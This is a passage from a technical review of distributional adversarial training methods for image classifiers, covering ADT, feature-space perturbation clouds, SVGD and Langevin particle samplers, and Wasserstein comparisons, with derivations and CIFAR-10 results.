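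Danskin's theorem, which justifies the two-stage update in pointwise training, requires the adversary's set of options to be compact. The epsilon-ball is compact, but the set of all densities on it is not, because a sequence of ever narrower densities can converge to a point mass, which has no density.

Dong and colleagues therefore assume that the densities in the family have a common upper bound and are equicontinuous, which roughly means that none of them varies faster than a common rate allows. If the family is also closed, the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem makes it compact and Danskin's theorem applies. Write $J(p,\theta)$ for the expected loss plus the entropy term and $\rho(\theta)$ for its maximum over $p$. Then $\rho$ has a derivative in every direction $v$, equal to the largest value of $v^\top\nabla_\theta J(p,\theta)$ among the maximising distributions. If there is only one maximiser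 $p^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(p^*,\theta).$$

The squeezed Gaussians meet the assumption if $m$ and $s$ stay within fixed limits, including a lower limit on $s$. Dong and colleagues argue that the entropy term keeps $m$ and $s$ within these limits, and suggest clipping any values that fall outside them. The theorem applies to the exact maximiser, but seven ascent steps only find an approximate one, as is also the case with PGD.

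### Two cheaper versions

With five samples per step, ADT takes nearly five times as long as PGD training. To save time, Dong and colleagues trained a generator network to produce the distributions. The generator is trained by gradient ascent at the same time as the classifier is trained by gradient descent, with one sample per image. Both versions of ADT that use a generator are faster than PGD training.

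In the first, the generator outputs the means and standard deviations of the squeezed Gaussian. It takes as input the image and two loss gradients, one at the clean image and one at its FGSM example, because earlier work had found that using the image alone gives poor results.

In the second, the generator also receives 64 random numbers $z$ and outputs a perturbation directly. This allows more complicated distributions, but there is no formula for the density and hence none for the entropy. Dong and colleagues replace the entropy with a lower bound, which needs a third network $q$ that tries to recover $z$ from the perturbation:

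$$H(p) \ge \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q(z \mid \delta(z))\big] + \text{constant}.$$

If the generator ignored $z$ and always returned the same perturbation, $q$ could not infer $z$ from it, and the bound would be low. The bound rises when different values of $z$ lead to recognisably different perturbations. A distribution generated from 64 numbers has no density in 3,072 dimensions, so the derivation adds a little Gaussian noise of fixed width to each output. The convergence argument doesn't cover this version, because Dong and colleagues cannot show that its densities meet the argument's assumption.

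### Results

Dong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 with a large network, WRN-28-10. In the last column of the table, an image counts as robust only if it survives all six attacks. The attacks are FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, a PGD variant with momentum, another with a margin loss, and an attack that pushes the network's internal features towards those of an image from another class.

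| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.91% | 58.30% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| ADT, Gaussian fitted to each image | 86.89% | 60.41% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| ADT, generator outputs a Gaussian | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| ADT, generator outputs samples | 88.00% | 64.89% | 51.23% | 49.81% |
| L2L, generator outputs one point | 88.15% | 65.50% | 47.14% | not given |

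Fitting a Gaussian distribution of perturbations to each image gained 2.3 points over PGD training at the same clean accuracy. The gain was 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at a radius of 4/255.

Classifiers trained with the generators do slightly worse against the full set of attacks. Dong and colleagues suspect that the generators lack the capacity to find the right region for every image. Using the distributions to attack an undefended network supports this. A Gaussian fitted to each image reduced accuracy to zero, as PGD did, but the generators left 9% to 10% of the images correctly classified. The more flexible generator was no better than the Gaussian one. Classifiers trained with a generator are also unusually accurate under FGSM compared with PGD, perhaps because a generator that receives the FGSM gradient tends to produce FGSM-like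 perturbations.

ADT can use other losses, such as the TRADES loss. With $\beta = 6$ and a somewhat deeper network, robust accuracy under all attacks rose from 52.64% to 54.21%. With $\beta = 1$, the generator that outputs a Gaussian did best, at 50.78% compared with 49.05% for the per-image Gaussian and 47.75% for TRADES, so the versions of ADT do not always rank in the same order.

The gain is smaller against a better baseline. Dong and colleagues reproduced a PGD-trained network with tuned weight decay and early stopping, and trained ADT with the same settings. Under PGD-100, robust accuracy rose from 54.20% to 55.01% with the per-image Gaussian, and by less than half a point with either generator. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers' only criticism had been the lack of a comparison with state-of-the-art adversarial training. The paper doesn't report results under AutoAttack,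 which could erase the 0.8-point gain.

Tests with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, give some evidence against gradient masking. SPSA was weaker than the gradient attacks on every model, as it should be without masking. Under its strongest setting, accuracy was 54.37% for the PGD-trained network and 56.27% for ADT.

### Diversity or smoothing

Dong and colleagues say the gain arises because the learned distribution contains more diverse adversarial examples than PGD finds, and training on these flattens the loss around each image. To measure diversity, they attacked a conventionally trained network on 100 test images. The average Euclidean distance between samples from the learned distribution was 1.95, compared with 1.56 between the endpoints of PGD runs from random starts.

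For comparison, two uniformly random points in the ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are about 1.42 apart, and two random corners about 2.46. So PGD endpoints are no more clustered than random points, which agrees with what Mądry and colleagues found. Dong and colleagues' plots show the PGD samples bunched together, but they display only two of the 3,072 dimensions. The ADT samples are further apart than uniformly random points. The entropy term favours the uniform distribution, so it can't explain all of this spread, and the adversary must also be pushing pixel values towards the edges of their range.

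The improvement over PGD training probably doesn't come from more damaging perturbations. With 20 ascent steps and ten samples per step, the per-image distribution reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD. Extra computation isn't a convincing explanation either, because the generator versions beat PGD training with less computation. The per-image version, however, computes five times as many gradients in its inner loop as PGD training, and Dong and colleagues didn't give PGD the same budget.

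Diversity and smoothing are also hard to separate mathematically. In the Gaussian versions, the noise in each pixel value is independent of the others. Let $\bar\delta$ be the mean perturbation and $v_j$ the variance of pixel value $j$. To second order,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta)] \approx \ell(\bar\delta) + \frac12\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\delta_j^2}(\bar\delta).$$

Training on the cloud thus lowers the loss at its centre and also lowers the curvature there, in proportion to the spread. On this approximation, more diversity only means a larger penalty on curvature. The approximation is crude for a cloud this wide, but it shows how little diversity the Gaussian family can express. If two very different perturbations fool the classifier but mixtures of them do not, independent noise cannot put its probability mass on just those two.

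The last row of the table is the closest the paper comes to a controlled test of whether a distribution helps. It shows L2L, an earlier method whose generator outputs a single perturbation, which Dong and colleagues trained with the same generator and classifier architectures as ADT. Under PGD-100, L2L scored about four points below the two generator versions of ADT, and also below PGD training. A distribution therefore seems to help when a generator supplies the perturbations. But Dong and colleagues had failed to reproduce the published L2L results and used ADT's training settings instead, which may not suit L2L. The classifier may also overfit easily to a deterministic generator, in which case any source of noise would help.

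They also varied the entropy weight from 0 to 1 for the generator that outputs a Gaussian. Larger weights generally increased both entropy and robustness, but too large a weight reduced robustness. Both explanations predict this. The chosen weight of 0.01 is also puzzling. With the entropy summed, as in the formula above, this weight made the exact Gibbs distribution nearly uniform and almost harmless in the earlier linear example, whereas ADT's learned distributions match PGD in strength. If the code averages the entropy over pixel values instead, that would explain the difference. Either way, someone implementing ADT should tune the weight rather than reuse 0.01.

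As evidence of smoothing, Dong and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and estimated the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, on 1,000 test images. Both showed a flatter loss for ADT than for PGD training. We would expect this if flattening causes robustness, but a classifier that became more robust for some other reason could also have a flatter loss.

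Two further comparisons, which the ADT paper does not include, would help to separate the explanations. The first is to train on several PGD endpoints per image, which adds diverse perturbations without a learned distribution. The second is to add independent noise of matching variance to a single PGD endpoint.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, come close to making the second comparison, but on a much easier task. They train Bayesian networks, which keep a distribution over their weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, attacking half of each training batch. At an $L_2$ radius of 2, training on a deterministic one-step attack gave 14% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Adding Gaussian noise to the same one-step attack gave 67%. Using a second network to learn the attack distribution gave 60%, which was no better than adding fixed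 noise.

The jump from 14% to 67% is probably weak evidence about ADT, because the deterministic baseline was poor. That baseline had a clean accuracy of 87%, compared with 96% for the undefended network, and it used one-step training, where overfitting to the attack is worst. ADT's baseline trains on seven-step PGD, so there is much less for noise to correct.

Arce and colleagues also derive a different way to average over a cloud. They treat the attack as random, so the likelihood of a label is its average probability over the possible attacks, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that average. ADT instead averages minus the logarithm of each probability, which gives an upper bound on this loss. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999 under one sampled perturbation and 0.001 under another, ADT's average is 3.45, while the other loss is only 0.69. ADT's average is thus much more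 sensitive to a few damaging samples, which seems right for an adversarial setting. In practice, Arce and colleagues optimise the same average as ADT because it is easier to estimate.

### Clouds of features instead of pixels

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2024) models the distribution of perturbations inside the network. (The first author is a different Dong.) An intermediate layer of an image classifier produces channels, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern in the image. The method runs PGD once and calculates the mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$ of each channel for the resulting adversarial example. It then estimates how much these two statistics vary, using the intermediate points of the PGD run and the adversarial examples for the same image from the previous three epochs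 (passes through the training data). PGD has already computed all of these, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

Writing $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ for the estimated variations and $h$ for the values in a channel, a draw from the cloud is

$$\tilde h = (b + u\,\Delta_b)\,\frac{h-a}{b} + (a + w\,\Delta_a), \qquad u, w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and its estimated variation is 0.05, a draw of $w = -1$ shifts the mean to 0.35. The channel's spatial pattern stays the same.

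To justify the Gaussian form, Dong, Qu and colleagues generated 1,000 PGD examples per CIFAR-10 image and applied the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality to their features. They report that 97.4% passed, with a mean p-value of 0.51. Truly normal data would pass about 95% of the time with a mean p-value of 0.5, so the fit looks good. But the test normally examines one variable at a time, and variables that are each normal may not be jointly Gaussian. The sampled features also might not correspond to any image within the epsilon-ball, and this step doesn't search for a high loss. The result is a distribution around a PGD example, which is weaker than an adversarial distribution in the sense used so far.

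TRADES trains the network's prediction on an adversarial image to match its prediction on the clean image, even when the clean prediction is wrong. Dong, Qu and colleagues therefore first move the clean image one step of up to 8/255 down the gradient of the loss, which makes the correct class more probable. They then add a distribution of perturbations to its features, as they do for the adversarial image, and penalise the KL divergence between the network's predictions on samples from the two distributions. A second penalty compares Gaussians fitted to the two sets of channel statistics, and a third makes the loss gradients at the two images similar.

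On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the full method reached 86.78% clean accuracy and 51.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. Adding only the cloud around the adversarial features raised robust accuracy to 50.35%, about half of the full gain. The other half comes from the improved reference and the gradient matching. With a larger network and additional synthetic training images, the method's lead over the best existing recipe shrank to about 0.7 points (64.03% compared with 63.35%).

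In one ablation, they estimated the variation from separate PGD runs instead of recycled points. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.24% with three runs, 50.43% with ten and 50.57% with fifteen. Recycling gave 50.35% in about a seventh of the time that ten runs took. More diverse samples therefore improve the estimate of the spread, but recycled points work almost as well. In another ablation, they replaced the estimated spread with a standard deviation of 1 around the adversarial statistics. Robust accuracy fell to 47.86%, below TRADES, so noise of an arbitrary size can be harmful. They didn't test smaller fixed standard deviations, so the benefit may come from choosing a suitable size rather than from fitting the spread to each image.

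Noise in the features also can't replace noise in the input when training uses one-step attacks. At a radius of 10/255, the one-step method RS-FGSM fell to 0.00% robust accuracy with or without the feature clouds. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise to the image before its single step, reached 41.54% without the clouds and 43.08% with them.

The current version of the paper, retitled *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, adds an evolutionary search. The PGD run guides the search through possible features, and the classifier trains on those with the highest fitness scores. The improvement over the first version seems small. When training and testing both used 16/255, robust accuracy was 22.24% for the original method and 22.59% for the new one, compared with 18.70% for TRADES. When the new method and TRADES both train at 8/255, the new method is more accurate at every tested radius up to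 14/255, but TRADES is 0.76 points ahead at 16/255.

### Learned distributions and probabilistic robustness

Some recent work learns distributions of perturbations for a different goal, probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a classifier withstands a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. If a classifier fails on one draw in a million for an image, its probabilistic robustness on that image is almost perfect, but the image still has an adversarial example and does not count towards robust accuracy.

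Because the choice of distribution is very important here, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes learning it from data to get a conservative estimate. The method uses a mixture of Gaussians and, like ADT, keeps the samples in the ball with a scaled tanh. Unlike ADT's single Gaussian, a mixture can put its mass on several separate groups of perturbations. Choosing a component at random is not differentiable, so during training the method replaces the choice with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. A full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image would have more than nine million entries, so the method learns a distribution over smaller perturbations and enlarges them to the size of the image. The estimate is only conservative relative to the chosen family of distributions, since an unrestricted search would collapse to a single point.

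*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains with an adversarial distribution. It builds on earlier work that generates adversarial examples with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient and adds noise at each step, so that its endpoints are samples from a distribution. The paper derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness from a KL divergence between two distributions and trains the classifier to raise this bound. Probabilistic robustness improved consistently in the experiments, and a scaling factor from the derivation also improved PGD training. The gains in probabilistic robustness are not comparable with ADT's gains in robust accuracy, because average accuracy over random perturbations can rise while worst-case accuracy stays the same.

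## Sampling the neighbourhood of an image with interacting particles

ADT requires choosing a family of distributions before training starts, and its main version, which uses independent Gaussian noise in each pixel value, cannot put mass on two separate groups of perturbations. A set of samples can cover separate groups without a predefined family, so several methods keep a handful of changed copies of each image, known as particles, and move them through the epsilon-ball to approximate the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. Most of these methods use Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a deterministic sampling algorithm from Bayesian statistics.

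### The SVGD update

SVGD only needs the gradient of the log density. For the Gibbs distribution the log density is $\ell/\tau - \log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for every perturbation, so the gradient is $\nabla\ell/\tau$ and the intractable integral drops out. With $n$ particles $x_1,\dots,x_n$ around an image $x$, each iteration moves every particle by

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\phi(x_i)\big),\qquad \phi(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\frac{\nabla\ell(x_j)}{\tau}+\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big].$$

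The kernel $k$ measures how close two particles are. The usual choice is $k(u,v)=\exp(-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 when the particles coincide and falls towards zero when they are a few widths $\sigma$ apart. The first term in the bracket moves a particle towards higher loss, along an average of the loss gradients at all the particles that gives closer ones more weight. The second term equals $k(x_j,x_i)\,(x_i-x_j)/\sigma^2$, which points from $x_j$ to $x_i$ and so pushes the two apart.

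Suppose two particles sit at 0 and 1 on a line, the loss rises with slope 1 everywhere, and $\tau=\sigma=1$. The kernel between them is 0.61. For the particle at 0, the uphill pull is $1+0.61$ and the repulsion is $-0.61$, and dividing their sum by the number of particles gives $\phi=0.5$. For the particle at 1, the pull is the same but the repulsion is $+0.61$, so $\phi=1.11$. Both particles move uphill, but the one at 1 moves faster, so the gap between them widens.

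With a single particle, the kernel is 1, its gradient is zero, and $\phi$ reduces to $\nabla\ell/\tau$. This is gradient ascent, or PGD if the algorithm keeps only the sign of each component. The temperature affects at most the step size. The particle therefore moves toward a peak of the loss even when the Gibbs distribution is nearly uniform, so it is not a sample from that distribution.

### Adversarial local distribution regularisation

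Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization*, replace the inner maximisation of adversarial training with a Gibbs distribution over the ball, at a temperature of 1. They then train the classifier to make this distribution as uniform as possible. The regulariser is the negative entropy, which for this density is

$$-H(p)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell]-\log Z.$$

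It is smallest when the loss is constant across the ball. The classifier therefore raises the entropy by flattening its own loss, whereas in ADT entropy keeps the adversary from collapsing onto a point.

The loss inside the exponential can be the cross-entropy, as in PGD training, or the KL divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, as in TRADES. With cross-entropy, a classifier that is equally wrong everywhere in the ball also has a flat loss, so the regulariser must be combined with a classification loss. The KL divergence is zero at the clean image, so if it is flat, it is zero throughout the ball and the prediction is the same for every perturbed image.

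Nguyen-Duc and colleagues describe the method as a general form of PGD training, TRADES and virtual adversarial training (VAT). *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) introduced VAT, which penalises changes of prediction near each image without using its label, so it also works on unlabelled images. With only one particle, the method's update is a PGD attack if the particle climbs the cross-entropy, and the inner search of TRADES or, without labels, of VAT if it climbs the KL divergence. These older methods therefore match the one-particle algorithm, but they are not rougher ways of sampling the same distribution, because a single particle carries no information about the distribution's spread.

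On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues report better robustness than PGD training, TRADES and ADT. The clearest figures on the number of particles come from a different task, semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training images have labels and the measure is clean accuracy. Phan and colleagues give the results for VAT, for the method of Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, and for their own method, GLOT-DR:

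| Particles per image | VAT | Adversarial local distribution | GLOT-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |

If the VAT column uses separate random starts, as it seems to, this is the best available evidence that interaction between particles is useful. Extra VAT examples brought no improvement, while going from one particle to four in the interacting method gained 1.6 points. But the two methods already differ by 0.7 points with one particle, when there can be no interaction, so they must differ in some other way. The drop at eight particles is also hard to explain if more particles simply give a better approximation.

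### Particles from a teacher network

The same group applied the idea to knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). Their goal was to improve the student's accuracy on clean images, not its robustness. *Adversarial local distribution regularization for knowledge distillation* (Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues) runs SVGD against the fixed teacher, with the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions on the clean and perturbed images as the loss. The resulting particles lie near the teacher's decision boundaries. The student then learns to match the teacher's cross-entropy at each particle, with the squared difference as the penalty.

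With four particles per image, the penalty improved the student for many existing distillation methods on CIFAR-100. It also improved the student for all five methods tested on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million larger photographs. The ImageNet teacher had an accuracy of 73.31%, and the student reached 69.75% without distillation. Raising the number of particles from zero to four could improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, but for one pair of networks accuracy fell again at eight.

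They attribute the gains to diversity. As a test, they compared their particles with the endpoints of BSS, an earlier attack designed for distillation, run from several random starts, and found that the particles were further apart. But the test used only three images, and BSS differs from SVGD in more than the repulsion term. A fairer baseline would be the same algorithm without that term.

### GLOT-DR: a pinned copy beside the moving ones

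Phan and colleagues wanted a version of WDRO that could include penalties such as the one in TRADES. In ordinary WDRO, the loss depends only on the moved image, so it cannot include a term that compares the moved image with the original or one that compares whole batches.

Their solution is to change what counts as one data point. They replace each image with a tuple of $n+1$ identical copies, numbered from 0 to $n$, and let the adversary move the tuple at a cost of

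$$\infty\cdot\|x_0-\tilde x_0\|^q+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x_j-\tilde x_j\|^q+\infty\cdot d(y,\tilde y),$$

where a tilde marks the moved version, $d$ is a distance between labels, and infinity times zero counts as zero. Any movement of copy 0 or change of label would make the cost infinite, so copy 0 stays at the original image as an anchor. The other $n$ copies become the perturbed images. The loss can now depend on the anchor and the perturbed copies together, because they belong to the same tuple.

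The adversary's budget limits the average cost, after taking the $q$-th root, to $\epsilon$. For finite $q$ the copies share this budget. With $q=2$ and a budget of 5, two copies of a single image could move by 3 and 4, since $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, or one could move by 5 while the other stays put. As $q$ goes to infinity, only the longest move counts, so every copy may move by up to 5 whatever the others do. After adding entropy, Phan and colleagues get a closed form in this limit. The copies are independent draws from

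$$p(\tilde x)\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(\tilde x,y)+c\,s(x,\tilde x)}{\tau}\Big)\quad\text{on the ball around } x,$$

where $s$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over both orders, and $c$ is its weight. Projected SVGD supplies the approximate draws.

The full method also has a global term, which for adversarial training is a Wasserstein distance between the clean and perturbed batches, measured on the network's features and predictions. The closed form assumes that this term depends only on the anchors and therefore cancels from the density. In adversarial training it also depends on the perturbed copies, so the theorem does not cover this case. In practice, the method uses the global term only to update the classifier's weights and moves the particles without it.

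The global term has another problem as printed. It is meant to move each adversarial example towards clean images of the same class, but the formula multiplies the cost of a pair by 1 if the labels match and by 0 if they differ, so pairs from different classes have zero cost. Whenever no class makes up more than half the batch, a coupling can use only such pairs, and the term is zero. Presumably the code forbids pairing images of different classes.

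Phan and colleagues tested GLOT-DR with a ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at a radius of 8/255. The B&B attack in the last column starts from a PGD example and searches along the decision boundary for a smaller perturbation.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-200 | AutoAttack | B&B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.36% | 52.21% | 49.00% | 48.50% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 53.11% | 49.77% | 49.02% |
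| ADT, Gaussian fitted to each image | 83.02% | 45.80% | 45.80% | 46.50% |
| ADT, generator outputs a Gaussian | 84.11% | 46.10% | 44.50% | 45.83% |
| GLOT-DR | 84.13% | 53.18% | 49.94% | 49.40% |

The gain over TRADES under AutoAttack is 0.17 points, or 17 images. Phan and colleagues' reproductions of the two baselines scored 0.5 and 0.7 points higher than the published figures for the same training settings, so this gain is well within the variation between implementations. The 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy at equal robustness is more convincing. Compared with PGD training, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both improve by a little under one point.

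The particle method leads ADT by about seven points under PGD-200, but I would not take this as evidence that particles work better than Gaussians. ADT loses to PGD training by more than six points here, whereas in Dong and colleagues' experiments it beat PGD training, though by only 0.8 points against the tuned baseline. Something about the ADT runs probably did not suit this network or training schedule.

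The adversarial experiment does not separate the local and global terms, so how much each adds to robustness is unknown. Phan and colleagues did test each term alone in domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled images of one kind, such as shop photographs, and must classify unlabelled images of another kind, such as webcam pictures. On the Office-31 dataset, accuracy was 84.3% with the global term alone, 85.4% with the local term alone and 87.4% with both. In semi-supervised learning, the local term beat VAT by about 0.5 points with one particle and 1.5 with four. Adding the global term gained roughly another point and increased training time by 25%.

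### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling gets its diversity from random noise instead of repulsion. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, arrive at it by rewriting the worst-case loss. For each image they introduce a number $t$ and require $\ell(\delta)\le t$ for every perturbation in the ball. The smallest $t$ that satisfies all these constraints is the maximum loss. Lagrangian duality attaches a non-negative multiplier to each constraint, and the multipliers for one image integrate to 1, so they form a probability density over perturbations. Robey and colleagues give its form as

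$$p(\delta)=\frac{\max(0,\;\ell(\delta)-\nu)}{\kappa},$$

where the threshold $\nu$ makes the density integrate to 1 for a given scale $\kappa$. The density grows in proportion to the loss above the threshold, whereas the Gibbs density grows exponentially. For three perturbations with losses of 0.2, 2.0 and 2.1, a scale of 0.3 gives a threshold of 1.9 and weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. A scale of 4.3 gives a threshold of 0 and weights of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.49.

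Robey and colleagues present this density as a maximiser of the expected loss and conclude that the optimal distribution is not a point mass. The collapse argument contradicts this for any continuous loss with a single peak. The formula is exact for a slightly different problem, in which the adversary maximises the expected loss minus a penalty of $\frac{\kappa}{2}\int p^2$. This penalty plays the same role as the entropy term in the Gibbs case.

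With fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ at every step, the Langevin update is

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\nabla\log p(\delta)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi\big).$$

If the threshold is 0, then $\nabla\log p=\nabla\ell/\ell$, which has the same signs as the loss gradient. Removing the noise and keeping only the signs therefore gives PGD, which Robey and colleagues treat as a limiting case of their hybrid sampler. A single Langevin chain approaches a true sample if it runs long enough, unlike a lone SVGD particle.

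Their ResNet-18 exceeded 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with more than 85% on clean images. On the same architecture, TRADES with $\beta=5$ reached 50.6% under attack and 81.7% on clean images, although the attacks may not be identical. Besides using the sampler, the method minimises the worst-case loss subject to a limit on the clean loss, and adjusts the weight between the two losses during training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that loosening this limit lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy on both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. The good clean accuracy may therefore come more from the limit than from the sampling.

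### Do the particles interact in high dimensions?

SVGD has a known weakness in high dimensions. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, a paper on generating diverse images and molecules, note that SVGD's particles collapse onto a few peaks near their starting points and miss isolated ones. They attribute this to averaging gradients over neighbouring particles.

Two particles are enough to show the problem. Let the target be a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, with the particles at $u$ and $-u$. Phan and colleagues set the kernel width by the rule from the original SVGD paper, which bases it on the median distance between particles. For two particles at a distance $r$, the rule gives $2\sigma^2=r^2/\log 2$ and a kernel value of 1/2. The update becomes

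$$\phi(u)=\frac12\Big[-u+\frac12u+\frac{u}{\sigma^2}\Big],$$

which is zero when $\sigma^2=2$, or $r=2\sqrt{\log 2}\approx1.67$. The particles settle at this distance whatever the dimension. Two independent draws from the target are typically $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, which is 1.4 on a line but 78 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A pair that represents the spread well in one dimension is almost a single point at image scale.

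There is little direct evidence on images. Corso and colleagues report that SVGD's averaged gradients produced blurry pictures in image generation. Their method keeps the repulsion but lets each sample follow its own gradient, which made generated images more diverse without reducing quality. But the distribution of natural photographs is very different from a Gibbs distribution in a small ball. In adversarial training, the particles start at scattered random points and take only a few steps, so they have little time to cluster. Mądry and colleagues also found that separate PGD runs end about as far apart as random points. The more likely problem is therefore that repulsion adds little to the diversity that random starts already provide.

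In the distillation experiments, the repulsion between particles may have had no effect. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues set the kernel width to 0.001. In their diversity test, the squared distance between two particles was above 0.1, so the kernel's value was below $e^{-50{,}000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Each particle then follows only its own gradient, and because the algorithm rescales every step to a fixed length, the factor $1/n$ has no effect either. Unless the code uses a different width, the method amounts to ordinary gradient ascent from several random starts, and its greater diversity than BSS must come from other differences between the attacks.

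The temperature in GLOT-DR gives a separate reason to doubt that the particles are samples from the stated distribution. Phan and colleagues' setting corresponds to $\tau=10$. In the earlier linear example, where the loss rises by 2 from the centre of the ball to its worst corner, the exact Gibbs distribution at this temperature raises the expected loss by only about 0.00004. If the loss were multiplied by 50, the largest local weight they report for any of their other tasks, the rise would still be only about 0.002. The density of Robey and colleagues with a threshold of 0 has a similarly small effect, raising the expected loss by 0.0002 if the loss at the centre is 2.

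True samples from either distribution would be close to uniform noise, and training on uniform noise should give little protection against PGD. Yet both methods produced networks with roughly 50% robust accuracy. Their samplers therefore probably increased the loss much as PGD does, with some added variety, and stopped long before reaching the distributions in the theory.

An experiment could measure how much the interaction contributes by comparing $n$ SVGD particles with $n$ independent PGD runs, using the same number of gradient computations and evaluating both with AutoAttack. The closest result to a controlled comparison of particle counts with error bars again comes from another task. Phan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit datasets, ten times per setting. Average accuracy was 60.82% with one particle, 60.81% with two and 61.13% with four,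 with standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 points.

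## Comparing the neighbourhood of an image with that of its adversarial example

The methods so far place a cloud of perturbed copies around one image $x$. An extension is to place a second cloud around its adversarial example $x'$ and train the network to treat the two clouds alike. This can improve on comparing $x$ with $x'$ directly only if the clouds carry information that the two points lack.

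### Two clouds of the same shape

Suppose both images receive the same kind of random noise $z$, so that the clouds are the distributions of $x+z$ and $x'+z$. The second cloud is then a shifted copy of the first. Write $s=\|x'-x\|$ for the length of the shift. For every $p\ge 1$, including infinity,

$$W_p(x+z,\;x'+z)=s.$$

The coupling that pairs each $x+z$ with its own $x'+z$ moves all the mass by exactly $s$, so the distance is at most $s$. No coupling can do better, because the average length of the moves is at least the distance between the two means:

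$$\big(\mathbb{E}\|u-v\|^p\big)^{1/p}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\|u-v\|\;\ge\;\|\mathbb{E}u-\mathbb{E}v\|=s.$$

The result holds for any norm and any noise with a finite mean, however wide. Limiting the $W_\infty$ distance between the clouds to 8/255 is therefore the same as limiting the perturbation to 8/255. The distance also doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training cannot reduce it.

If the distributions differ in shape, the distance between them changes, but not always in a useful way. For Gaussian noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in each of $D$ pixel values, the squared $W_2$ distance is $s^2+D(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. On CIFAR-10, where $D$ is 3,072, a difference of only 0.01 between the standard deviations contributes as much as a shift of 0.55 between the centres. This contribution is meaningless if the designer sets the standard deviations by hand. It could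 be informative if an algorithm fitted each distribution to the classifier's loss, as ADT does, because the shapes would then reflect how the loss varies around each image.

Estimating the distance from samples is also difficult. With a standard deviation of 0.5, two independent draws from the same cloud are about 39 apart. Shifting one of the clouds by 0.5 increases this distance by only about 0.003. The best pairing of a few dozen samples from each cloud therefore gives a distance of nearly 39 with or without the shift. Using the same noise vectors for both clouds solves this problem, but then the calculation just returns $s$.

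### After the network

The comparison can become informative once both clouds have passed through the network. Let $F$ map an image to its features, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $F$, meaning that $\|F(u)-F(v)\|\le L\|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$. Passing every pair $(x+z, x'+z)$ through $F$ gives a coupling of the two feature clouds, so

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}F(x+z)-\mathbb{E}F(x'+z)\big\|\;\le\;W_p\big(F(x+z),F(x'+z)\big)\;\le\;L\,s.$$

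The upper bound is usually too loose to be useful. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that computing the smallest $L$ is NP-hard, and that upper bounds on it reach about a million for standard networks such as AlexNet. With a shift of 0.5, the feature clouds could then be up to about 500,000 apart without violating the bound.

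If the network is linear over the region that both clouds cover, the feature clouds are again shifted copies of each other, and the distance between them is $\|F(x')-F(x)\|$. Comparing clouds therefore adds information only where the network is nonlinear. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,t-1)$ for an input $t$, with the image at 0 and the adversarial example at 1. The unit outputs 0 for both. If each cloud has half its mass 0.5 below its centre and half 0.5 above, the first cloud still gives only zeros, but the second gives 0 and 0.5 in equal parts, so $W_1$ is 0.25. Comparing the clouds thus shows that the adversarial example lies at the edge of the region where the unit responds.

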